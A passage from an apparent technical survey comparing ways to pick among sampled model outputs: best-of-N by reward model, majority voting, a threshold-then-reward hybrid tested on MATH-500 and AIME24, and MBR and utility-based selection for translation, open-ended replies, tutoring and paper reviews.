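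Their remedy reverses the order of the two-stage pipeline. It removes every answer whose share of the samples is below a threshold, then picks the remaining answer with the highest reward. In the coat example, a threshold of 20% would remove €240 and €45, and €80 would then beat €75 on average reward. The worst-case loss no longer grows with the pool. But the threshold has to be lower than the correct answer's share, which is unknown in practice, so the method can remove a rare correct answer that best-of-N would have found.

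Di and colleagues tested this on maths problems with the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B and a 7-billion-parameter reward model. On the 500 problems of MATH-500, with 500 samples per problem, best-of-N solved 83.6%, voting 86.4%, and the combined method between 86.0% and 87.4%, depending on the threshold. The best result is only five problems ahead of voting, and it came from the best of five thresholds tried on the same problems.

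On AIME24, a set of harder competition problems, voting did poorly regardless of the number of samples, and best-of-N tended to get worse as that number grew from 100 to 2,000. The combined method beat both with 200 or more samples.

*Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling* (2025) also found that majority voting did better than best-of-N on MATH, AIME and the science benchmark GPQA. These results depend on the reward models tested as well as the selection methods. A more accurate reward model would favour best-of-N, particularly on problems where most samples are wrong.

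### Outputs that are not near-paraphrases

Several findings from translation also hold for other outputs. The top score in a large pool overstates quality, choosing by agreement filters out rare errors but not common ones, and combining the two signals often works better than using either alone. Other findings depend on most translations of a sentence having nearly the same meaning.

One of these is the share of the pool that an exploit needs to win. In the parcel example, near-copies of an exploit had to make up about 47% of the pool, because good translations had high utilities when compared with one another. With exact matching, different answers add nothing to each other's scores, so 20% of the votes can be enough to win. A correct answer can win with that share if the wrong answers are scattered, but so can a repeated mistake if the correct answer has fewer votes.

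Open-ended requests cause a different problem. Two good replies to a request for travel advice might recommend different cities and share few words, so similarity to the other samples measures how typical a reply is more than how good it is. This may be why embedding similarity lowered the AlpacaEval win rate in Wu and colleagues' experiment. With Prometheus as the utility, however, the largest gains were on writing tasks, where good answers can differ most. Prometheus rates a reply's quality using the other answer as a guide, so the reply can get a high rating without resembling that answer.

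*Uncertainty-Aware Generation and Decision-Making Under Ambiguity* (Daheim and Gurevych, 2026) covers replies from an automated tutor, where good teachers may use different strategies for the same mistake, and reviews of scientific papers, where reviewers often disagree about the score. Daheim and Gurevych note that it is often hard to define a utility between two such texts. Their method rates how well each reply fits each possible teaching strategy, or how well each review fits each possible score, instead of comparing the outputs with one another. It then averages these ratings, weighting each by the probability of that strategy or score.

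This often improved the outputs. A more cautious rule, which picks the output with the best result in the worst plausible case, sometimes made them worse by favouring generic text. Ordinary MBR decoding could also favour vague replies on open-ended tasks, in the same way that it favoured the customer service reply that mixed two formats.
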